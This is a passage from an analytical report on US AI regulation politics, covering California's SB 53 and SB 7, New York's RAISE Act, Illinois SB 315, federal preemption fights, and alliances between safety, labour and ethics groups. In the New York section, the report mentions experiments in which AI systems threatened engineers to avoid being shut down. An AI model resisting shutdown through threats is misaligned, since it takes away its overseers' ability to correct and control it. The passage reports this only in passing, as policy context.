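The larger alliance made little visible difference in the Senate, where the final vote was 29–8 for SB 53 (California State Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025) and 30–9 for SB 1047. SB 53 did clearly better in the Assembly, passing 57–7 by Winshell's count, compared with 48–16 for SB 1047. (The Senate's floor analysis gives 45–7, but it was prepared before the roll call was available.) Some of the extra votes may have come from legislators who trusted Common Sense Media or the unions, and others from members relieved that business groups had softened their opposition. In any case, SB 1047 had already passed both chambers, and Newsom was the one the sponsors still had to convince.

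The labour federation's support probably did not convince the governor to sign SB 53. Two weeks after signing it, he vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated management that the federation had sponsored. If he had wanted to please the federation, he would more likely have signed SB 7. The children's groups could have had more influence, but nothing in the public record shows whether they did.

The bill's lighter requirements are a better explanation. The chamber had said in 2024 that no amount of clarification could fix SB 1047, but it opposed SB 53 only "unless amended" and thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements". Winshell reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047 by the time of the veto. Large AI companies still did not embrace SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international rules as complying with California's, Google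 took no public position, and Meta set up a political committee to fight AI regulation.

Making a bill lighter was not enough by itself to win Newsom's signature, though. He vetoed SB 7 even after the Assembly had cut it heavily. SB 7 would have burdened many more organizations than SB 53 did. Winshell names five companies that SB 53 covered at first, all of which already published something about their safety practices or could easily afford to. SB 7 would have applied to private employers throughout the state and to state and local government.

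Newsom's working group probably helped too. Wiener could present SB 53 as the advice of the governor's own experts, and Li's role made it harder for opponents to cite her against the bill. But the bill departed in important ways from that advice, which had recommended independent evaluation and protection for contractors and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Newsom would have had reason to complain about the September cuts if he had wanted the report turned into law. The report seems to have given him a reason to sign a frontier-model law without determining what the law contained.

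SB 53 did not address the objections to scope in Newsom's 2024 veto message. Like SB 1047, it covers only the largest models and contains nothing about critical decisions. It also places its heaviest duties on the richest companies. Scope was therefore probably not what mattered most to him. The liability, the shutdown requirement and the industry's opposition are more likely reasons for the veto, because those changed.

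Anthropic endorsed SB 53 late, after legislators had already made the cuts. The company is missing from the list of supporters that Senate staff checked on 9 September but is on the Assembly's list two days later. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said that without the law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The endorsement gave Newsom an answer to anyone who claimed that no AI company could accept the bill. But Anthropic had also written favourably about SB 1047, and he vetoed that bill. The endorsement looks more like a result of the lighter text than a separate cause of SB 53's success.

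The governor's earlier involvement in 2025 deserves more weight than the number of supporters. In 2024 Wiener complained that Newsom had not shared his objections while there was time to act on them. In 2025 the governor's office joined the discussions before the final vote. The sponsors made concessions on audits and penalties in return, but they had a much better idea of what he would sign.

### The bills on automated decisions

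The ethics and labour agenda had its own bills that year. SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covered software that helps employers decide whom to promote, discipline or dismiss. The final text, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), would have required employers to tell workers that they used such software. It would have barred employers from relying on the software alone to discipline or fire anyone, and from using it to infer a worker's race, religion or other protected status. Whenever an employer relied mainly on the software, a human reviewer would have had to consider other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file. Workers could have asked once a year for a copy of the data behind such a decision.

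The Assembly had already removed from the bill workers' rights to appeal, to correct errors in their data and to sue. It had also dropped the duties of companies that sell the software and made the fine a flat $500. In a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, the federation's president stressed that it did not ban the technology (Gonzalez, 2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation posted the letter on its website.

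The bill's opponents were familiar. CalChamber led the business coalition against it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7*, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7* also lists TechNet as an opponent. In *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025), CalChamber predicted "exorbitant new annual costs" even if only 2% of workers asked for their data. This supports Futerman's claim that both camps face the same opponent, at least for the trade associations.

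Bauer-Kahan had a broader bill, AB 1018, on systems that make important decisions about people. It was the closest thing in 2025 to the anti-discrimination law that ethics advocates want, but it did not become law that year.

A year later the unions did much better. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed five bills that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes as follows:

- SB 947, McNerney's successor to SB 7, forbids employers to discipline or fire workers by AI without human oversight and corroborating data.
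- SB 951 requires more information about layoffs that AI causes, and a state study of its effect on hiring.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1883 bans AI surveillance that tries to read workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems.
- AB 1979 keeps clinical decisions in the hands of licensed health professionals.

Narrower demands do not seem to explain SB 947's success. In June the bill restricted software that predicts workers' behaviour, a restriction the Assembly had cut from SB 7 (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 947*, 2026). The Senate vote was 28–9 for SB 7 and 29–9 for SB 947. As with SB 53, the governor's decision changed far more than the legislature's.

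AB 1331, by contrast, shrank drastically. In 2025 it would have limited surveillance in all private, off-duty areas at work and required employers to switch off monitoring tools when workers were off duty. The federation sponsored it with the Teamsters but without any safety group, so unions evidently also lose provisions when they campaign without safety groups.

The five new laws cover only part of the ethics agenda. They give some protection to workers whom software flags for dismissal, but none to tenants or borrowers whom a biased program rejects.

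### Whether the help went both ways

The labour federation, SEIU and TechEquity Action all supported SB 53. There is much less evidence that safety groups worked for the labour bills. No safety group sponsored SB 7 or any of the five laws of 2026. The committees' summaries of SB 7's supporters mention unions and advocacy groups, such as the nurses' association and an immigrant-rights coalition. A safety group could have sent a letter without being named in a summary, so this is weak evidence that none did. But a union that had hoped for a serious campaign in return would have had reason to be disappointed. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed the unions' 2026 letter to Congress on AI at work, though this took less effort than lobbying for a state bill.

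Wiener supported both agendas, and he voted for SB 7 in committee and on the Senate floor. The Assembly passed SB 7 on 11 September and SB 53 the next day. The Senate gave them final approval on 12 and 13 September, and both bills went to the governor.

The longer record is also evidence against the idea that one law uses up politicians' interest in AI. Newsom vetoed the safety camp's main bill in 2024 and the unions' main bill in 2025, and in each case he signed a successor the following year. SB 53 delayed the workplace rules by about a year at most, and the chamber's opposition would explain that delay equally well. However, California's unions are unusually powerful, so a civil-rights group in another state might not get a second chance so soon.

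Republican votes offer a small test of the fear that ethics demands drive conservatives away. All nine senators who voted against SB 7, a union bill, were Republicans, and all nine had voted for SB 53 in May, when it protected whistleblowers and planned a computing cluster. Eight senators opposed SB 53 once it also placed duties on developers. The bill still did not address discrimination, so regulating companies was apparently enough to lose about as many votes as SB 7 did.

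The two agendas came closest to holding each other back over audits. When Bauer-Kahan's committee added an audit requirement to SB 53, its staff noted a common objection that there were too few qualified auditors, which they had also heard about other AI auditing bills, including AB 1018. The tests are different, but a state scheme for training and accrediting auditors could serve both kinds of law. Neither camp got such a scheme in 2025, and the safety camp also lost its audit requirement.

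## New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature approved SB 53, a less strict bill on the same subject. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored RAISE. It is a useful second test because New York legislators promoted it alongside a bill against algorithmic discrimination, and the state Senate passed both on the same day. Only RAISE became law, after Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on rewriting it.

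Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that AI companies were not doing the safety checks they had promised the White House in 2023. He sent the largest of them a draft of the bill in 2024 and a second that December. He said some of the venture capital firms that later spent the most against the bill had never commented on it.

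### What the governor changed

The bill the legislature passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Senate voted 58–1 for it, according to PolicyRisk's *S 6953* (2025). Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. Only two Republicans in the California Assembly had voted for SB 1047.

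In New York, a governor can negotiate changes to a bill after it has passed, and sign it on the understanding that legislators will approve those changes the following year. Two people who had seen Hochul's changes told Issie Lapowsky, a journalist writing for Transformer, that in early December she proposed replacing the bill's whole text with California's SB 53, almost word for word. One of them described her message as "Take it or leave it." Hochul eventually made some concessions. The last column of the table draws on the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), and on IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

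| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, on evidence of increased risk | Only after harm | Within 72 hours, once the developer reasonably believes there has been an incident |
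| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main regulator | Attorney general | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office, funded by fees on developers, can write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote.

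The final law also lacks outside review of safety plans and protection for employees who report risks, both of which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists among the bill's four original aims. Accounts differ on when they were removed. An arts organisation told its members in November that the bill still contained both, but neither appears in Lapowsky's list of what Hochul wanted to cut, which suggests that legislators had already removed them.

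In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul explained that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Leading the Future, the industry's network of political committees, had just launched an advertisement against Bores, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed instead that it had "scared her". Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations have no effect on her decisions. Bores had also held a fundraiser that brought Hochul's campaign $250,000.

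According to the same sources, Hochul's proposal went beyond what the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had requested. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised her for largely matching the law to California's. As with the two California bills, there is no sign that the safety camp lost anything because of an ally's demand. The known cuts in December brought the text closer to a law that AI companies already had to follow.

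### The letters for and against

The bill's opponents organised early. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reproduces a letter that nine signatories sent to the legislature's leaders in May 2025. They objected to the yearly independent audits then in the draft and to holding developers responsible when other people misuse a model. They also asked why the bill exempted the state's own university computing project if AI models were so dangerous. Five days after the bill passed, NetChoice added in its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) that making companies publish safety information might violate their freedom of speech. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, warned that developers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them.

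The American Innovators Network, a group of start-ups and investors that includes Andreessen Horowitz, spent the most in Albany. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements. The Google advertisements alone appeared more than six million times.

New York has no equivalent of the lists of registered support that California's committees publish. The table therefore sorts people and organisations that took a position in letters, articles or announcements, and it is certainly incomplete. For example, Transformer mentions start-ups and investors among the supporters without naming them.

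| Kind | For RAISE | Against RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Geoffrey Hinton, writers on the forum LessWrong | |
| Labour and the arts | New York State AFL-CIO, president of the Public Employees Federation, Dance/NYC | |
| Parents and youth | ParentsTogether, more than 150 parents, youth activists | |
| Technology watchdogs and foundations | Tech Oversight Project, Accountable Tech, Omidyar Network | |
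| Civil rights and AI ethics institutes | None known | |
| Trade associations and industry groups | | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Engine, three software and computer associations, American Innovators Network, AI Alliance |
| Think tanks | | R Street, TechFreedom |

The gap in the fifth row resembles the one in California. A coalition letter from November might fill it, but The Tech Oversight Project (2025) quotes the letter in a press release without naming the other signatories. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society discussed the bill with Transformer but said only that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". Omidyar Network (2025), a funder from the ethics side and one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, went further, endorsing the bill and comparing safety plans to seat belts.

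Labour's support was more substantial than it had been for SB 1047. In November, Wayne Spence, the president of the Public Employees Federation, wrote a newspaper article with Bores, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025). They wrote about models that could help someone make a virus and experiments in which AI systems threatened engineers to avoid being shut down, but not about layoffs. Unions that join a safety campaign usually bring their own reasons, as the actors did in California, but Spence endorsed the safety camp's reasons. The state AFL-CIO's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) lists RAISE under the same heading as a law on government use of AI, as if both belonged to labour's agenda.

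Other allies described the bill in terms closer to their own concerns. Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) presented it as a step towards protecting "cultural and other workers", although the bill contained no rules about jobs. The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether organised the parents' letter, which went further. Some of the signatories had lost children to what they regarded as the harms of chatbots and social media. They told Hochul that companies would have to hold back a model with a "catastrophic failure mode", and their first example was a model that encourages minors to hurt themselves.

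That was a generous reading of a bill about mass casualties and enormous damage. A chatbot that endangers one child at a time would probably not have met its definition of critical harm. The parents' better argument was that social media companies had kept quiet about dangers they knew of, and that AI companies could do the same. But allies who support a bill because they believe it covers their problem may feel cheated when it doesn't. Safety groups that want to keep such allies should correct the mistake before the vote, even if it means losing a moving letter.

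The parents wrote on 12 December, during the negotiations. Safety advocates were lobbying too, and *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* (2025), a LessWrong post, urged readers to phone Hochul. Over the following days, she conceded the new office, the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat offences. This is better evidence that outside allies can help than anything in the record of SB 1047, because they applied pressure while the text could still change. However, the sponsors were also negotiating with her directly, and no public document shows whose pressure worked.

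### The bills on discrimination and work

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, chair of the Senate's technology committee, had written the bill that mattered most to the ethics camp, the New York AI Act. It covered automated decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. As EPIC (2026) explained in its testimony for the bill, companies would have to tell people before using AI for such a decision, let them opt out or appeal, and pay for regular independent audits.

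In its *New York Artificial Intelligence Act (S1169A) Memo of Support* (2025), the privacy group EPIC urged legislators to extend to private companies the protections they had already begun to apply to government. The Senate passed the bill the next day, 12 June 2025 (EPIC, 2025), but it died in the Assembly in January 2026 without a vote. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) reports that the Senate sent the bill to the Assembly again on 3 June 2026 and that it failed again.

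The bill seems to have become milder between the two attempts. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169* (2025) summarises a version that let individuals sue, while BillTrack50's *NY S01169* (2025) mentions only enforcement by the attorney general. If the bill did drop private lawsuits, that was not enough to win the Assembly's support.

Gonzalez had more success with a bill on government use of automated systems. It required regular assessments and human oversight of the systems public bodies use, for example in deciding on public assistance, according to QNS. It became law on the same day as RAISE and also needed an amendment. Under the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, local governments and public universities would only have to publish a list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions, "to the extent feasible". The law would expire in July 2028. The amendment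 keeps the unions' main gain, a rule that public employees may not lose their jobs, hours or bargaining rights because of AI.

So the governor's bargaining cut back the ethics and labour agenda as well as the safety camp's. On the ethics and labour side, unions kept more than the people a benefits program might wrongly turn down. An ethics group deciding whether to join a broad coalition should consider that a large ally from its own side can get most of what it wanted in the final negotiations while others lose.

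Progress on private workplaces was slower. A bill to restrict electronic monitoring and automated employment decisions went to the Senate's labour committee in May 2026, and FastDemocracy's *S 10290* (2026) records no further action. The unions' own priority that spring was a more modest law, requested in the New York State AFL-CIO's *Legislative Alert* (2026), that would make employers with at least 50 workers report each year on how AI had affected their workforce. Legislators passed a measure on AI in employment decisions before they adjourned, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), but another firm, Seyfarth (2026), warned that the governor might not decide on the session's employment bills until the end of December.

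### A joint package and separate campaigns

New York's legislators came close to treating the two agendas as one. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* describes a May 2025 news conference that Gonzalez and her colleagues held for a package of bills. The package included RAISE, the bill against algorithmic discrimination, and measures on lost jobs, the film industry and landlords' software. Unions, privacy advocates and children's online safety groups supported the effort. The bills remained separate, so nobody had to trade one camp's clauses for the other's.

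Congressional Republicans helped unite them by trying to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have blocked every bill in the package. Gonzalez and more than 50 other legislators wrote to the Speaker of the House in protest. Gounardes and his co-sponsor warned in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025) that AI systems can "fail, discriminate, manipulate", and that the ban would endanger civil rights as well as safety. They argued as a single coalition would, although their own bill contained nothing on discrimination.

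The opponents also treated the bills as a set. The American Innovators Network sent legislators one memo against RAISE, the New York AI Act and a bill on training data disclosure, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The network said it supported rules for "genuinely high-risk AI applications", yet it opposed the New York AI Act, which concerned such applications. Some opponents of SB 1047 had implied that the industry would accept the ethics camp's laws in place of the safety camp's, and the network's position is a reason to doubt that.

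The advocacy organisations were less united than the legislators. EPIC's memo does not mention RAISE, although it went out the day before the Senate voted on both bills, and the parents did not mention the New York AI Act. No safety group is publicly known to have offered help with the discrimination bill in return for support on RAISE. The unions are the clearest exception, since they worked on both subjects. On the whole, the two sets of advocates neither fought nor helped each other, and relied on sympathetic politicians to connect their work.

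RAISE affected fewer businesses than the New York AI Act, which probably explains why it passed more easily better than any rivalry between the camps does. The narrower bill also had the easier path in California. RAISE could have displaced the New York AI Act, since the Assembly passed one and left the other at the end of a crowded session. But the New York AI Act, a discrimination bill, failed again in 2026, after RAISE had passed. That June, legislators did pass bills on chatbots for children, toys containing chatbots, training data and AI in newsrooms. Gonzalez and Bores sponsored the chatbot bill together.

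RAISE doesn't address discrimination, but that did not protect it from partisan attack. The Trump administration has called laws like it "woke", and *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) gives RAISE as an example alongside Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination. But most Republicans in New York's Senate had voted for the bill. A safety advocate can therefore still win Republican votes in a state legislature with a narrow bill, but can't count on the administration to distinguish it from a law against discrimination.

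### Bores runs for Congress

Bores had meanwhile entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future, whose donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, made Bores its first target and accused him of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Bores warned that such spending would scare other legislators away from regulating AI, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

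The attack drew wealthy backers to Bores. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores ends in a draw* reports that groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him, while Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him. One committee supporting him had spent about $6 million by mid-June, and its largest donor was Public First Action, to which Anthropic had given $20 million. The filings are on the Campaign Finance Dashboard (2026).

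Bores, a champion of AI safety, lost on 23 June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 39.1% to 35.0%. Outside groups spent about $18 million on Lasher's side, nearly as much as on Bores's. That includes $10 million from a committee backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports. Excluding that committee, Bores's side spent more than twice as much as his opponents.

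The result is weak evidence of how voters feel about AI safety. Lasher had Nadler's support and had co-sponsored RAISE, so voters could not reject the law by choosing him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) therefore doubted that the industry's money had won the race or that later candidates would avoid the subject. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress had fought RAISE, told Fortune (2026) that the donors on Bores's side had wanted to be able to say they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". But he thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

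For the argument about a coalition, the source of the money matters more than the margin. According to The Verge Today (2026), Bores's campaign had never meant to make AI safety its main theme, and the rival committees forced that label on him. The article raised the possibility that corporate backing might be a liability even when it came from AI's "good guys". Ethics scholars had long complained that AI companies pay for the safety camp's influence, and a company that builds frontier models was helping to finance the campaign of the man who had written a law to regulate it. Unions or tenants' groups could have given Bores volunteers and a reputation that no AI company had paid for. It is unclear how much of that support he had, or whether it could have closed a four-point gap.

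### Illinois wins the audits

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, a frontier-model law based on those of California and New York. From 2028 it requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year, a duty that both of the other states had considered and dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditors must be competent and free of conflicts of interest, and that the audit reports must be published in some form. Companies must also give employees an anonymous way to report problems and monthly updates on their reports.

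Illinois SB 315 passed 110–0 in the House, with no Republican voting against it, and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois SB 315 Heads to Governor*. With majorities this large, the bill did not need a broad alliance to pass, and a union or civil-rights group that joined late could not have changed the result. Advocates may well have shaped the text, however, and Dougherty (2026) reports that they stood around Pritzker when he signed it.

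The companies' support looks more important. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, both backed SB 315, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Trade groups still objected, mostly over liability, the lack of settled standards and the effect on open-source work. The audit's terms may explain why the two developers were less worried. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether a company has kept to its own safety framework. They don't judge whether the framework is any good, so a company with a weak one can pass.

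Illinois also had the advantage of going third, because developers already had to publish a framework in California and would soon have to in New York. Requiring an audit of that framework was a smaller step than it would have been in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around such frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The sequence supports the patient strategy of passing a narrow law and strengthening it later, though the strengthening happened in a different state. It doesn't help the ethics camp in the same way, because the audits will cover whether a developer has managed catastrophic risks as it said it would, and no one will have to check whether an employer's hiring program treats applicants fairly.

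## Left-right alliances in Congress and the 2026 elections

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026, so anyone who wanted to pass or stop a federal AI law needed some Republican votes. Some safety advocates fear that they would lose those votes if they formed a coalition with civil-rights groups. Yet in 2025 conservatives and civil-rights groups both helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws. They have found it much harder to agree on what Congress should pass instead.

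### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's main budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models or automated decisions, blocking both New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination. The House passed the bill 215–214. In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority but may contain only provisions that affect spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

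Democrats, unions, consumer organisations, civil-rights groups and AI safety groups all opposed the moratorium. Among Republicans, Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and 17 governors also opposed it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the House bill but said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

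These opponents had different reasons. The governors were defending their states' powers, and Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. In late June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for children's safety and artists' likenesses. Critics on both sides thought the exceptions too weak, and she abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to delete the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voting to keep it.

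The margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to delete the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them. After Blackburn changed sides, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from a losing vote, and even Cruz voted to delete it. The result strongly suggests that enough Republicans were ready to break with their leaders, but it is weak evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

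Hawley and Blackburn kept their positions even though civil-rights groups shared them, which counts against the idea that any association with AI ethics drives conservatives away. But nobody had asked them to endorse a rule against discrimination. When Blackburn protected Tennessee's law, she also protected Colorado's without having to defend it.

### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, but that also failed. Leicht (2026) concluded in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that a single influential legislator can block such a last-minute addition and that every failed attempt uses up goodwill.

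In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how badly a state needs the money. Trump's main example of a harmful law was Colorado's act. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety. That exception offered one part of the alliance what it wanted. Leicht thought a child-safety bill was the most likely way to get preemption through Congress, because Democrats would find it hard to vote against one.

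The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, and CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* describes it as focused on overriding state rules. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were nonetheless increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

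By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. So the alliance, which included groups from both camps, had worked as a defence against it for a year and a half.

### A safety law in exchange for preemption

In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a bill that was harder for the alliance to reject. Their draft Great American AI Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules. The largest developers would also have been audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

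The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI. On paper, a state could still have banned discriminatory hiring software, but it could not have enforced its own frontier-model law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Safety groups argued that the preemption would reach further than its sponsors claimed.

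Two prominent safety groups opposed the draft. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum of state regulation into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed preemption, partly because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

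Leicht blames the alliance for this reaction. ARI had joined with unions, child-safety groups and populists to defeat the moratorium, and in his view most of them would never give up state laws for narrow safety rules. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that, by his account, ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. If he is right, this is a case of dilution, because a safety group turned down a safety law to keep its allies and ran advertisements mostly about those allies' concerns.

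To illustrate the difficulty, the table shows how three kinds of group might plausibly rank four possible outcomes. The rankings are not based on a survey.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group concerned only with catastrophe | Federal safety rules, and states may add more | Federal safety rules with preemption | State laws only | Moratorium without federal rules |
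| Union or child-safety group | Federal safety rules, and states may add more | State laws only | Federal safety rules with preemption | Moratorium without federal rules |
| Conservative defender of states' powers | State laws only | Federal safety rules, and states may add more | Federal safety rules with preemption | Moratorium without federal rules |

All three put the moratorium last, so they could fight it together without discussing anything else. But only the group concerned with catastrophe prefers the Obernolte–Trahan bargain to leaving regulation to the states. The first two groups most like federal rules that let states add more, but the conservative would find even those worse than leaving regulation to the states. Allies can block a bill if they all prefer the present situation to it, but to pass one they need a single text that they all prefer to the present situation, and there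 may not be one.

ARI may also have had good safety reasons for its choice. AI changes quickly, and Illinois was about to require audits that California and New York had dropped. A federal maximum would have stopped the next state from going further. Safety groups could also hope for a better offer after the elections. Their support might not have saved the draft anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil-society and labour groups all opposed it, and Leicht himself thought it was never likely to pass.

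In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It keeps the audits, incident reports and uniform national standards but leaves out the June draft's provisions on AI's effects on workers. Narrowing the bill did not bring a quick vote. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses.

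### Twenty organisations write to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders about a federal AI law. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they cited several whistleblowers' accounts and incidents over the summer involving groups of AI agents. They concluded that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

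They made three main requests:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should examine the models, and audits should be compulsory.
- Congress should set a minimum and let states go further, without trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

The first request goes beyond SB 53 and the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which let developers write their own safety frameworks. The organisations fall roughly into these groups:

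| Kind | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 7 | Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project |
| Consumer, technology and economic campaigners | 6 | Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Children, youth and families | 3 | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies |
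| Democratic reform | 2 | Common Cause, Issue One |
| Others | 2 | CommonDefense.us, Humans in Control |

At least half of the signatories to the September letter came from outside AI safety, including Consumer Reports, which tests cars and kitchen appliances, and Common Cause, which campaigns for fair elections. They still signed a letter that was mainly about catastrophe. When the Future of Life Institute announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, the institute's president talked about children, jobs and billionaires and left out extinction. The September letter gave the allies' own interests much less room. It mentioned further rules on children's chatbots as one of several measures that deserved attention, and its request about state laws protected whatever the states had already passed. This is evidence against the claim that allies always push catastrophic risk into the background,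 at least in a letter limited to frontier AI.

The letter is weaker evidence about the right. The Institute for Family Studies is the only plainly conservative organisation on the list, although Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, is a Republican strategist. The politicians and commentators who made the alliance famous did not sign. On the same day, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) described the backlash against AI as creating "strange bedfellows", but the letter's signatories were mostly safety groups and progressive or nonpartisan watchdogs.

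The letter is also not evidence that AI ethics and AI safety can share a platform. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society did not sign, and neither did the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights or any union. The letter does not mention discrimination, workplace surveillance or lost jobs. The drafters probably left these out because they were writing about frontier AI and asked for nothing outside that subject. They seem unlikely to have omitted discrimination just to please the right, since only one plainly conservative group signed.

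Even so, civil-rights groups would benefit if the Senate granted the third request, because a federal law that let states pass stricter rules would leave Colorado and New York free to regulate automated decisions. The ethics institutes could have supported that request, but signing the letter would also have meant accepting its language about existential risk, which several of their best-known scholars reject.

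Several of the signatories had worked together before. Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security Project Action's California branch had sponsored SB 53, and Common Sense Media had supported it. The Tech Oversight Project had campaigned for RAISE. These groups have something like a standing alliance on frontier models, but they have no common programme on other subjects.

### Requests and threats

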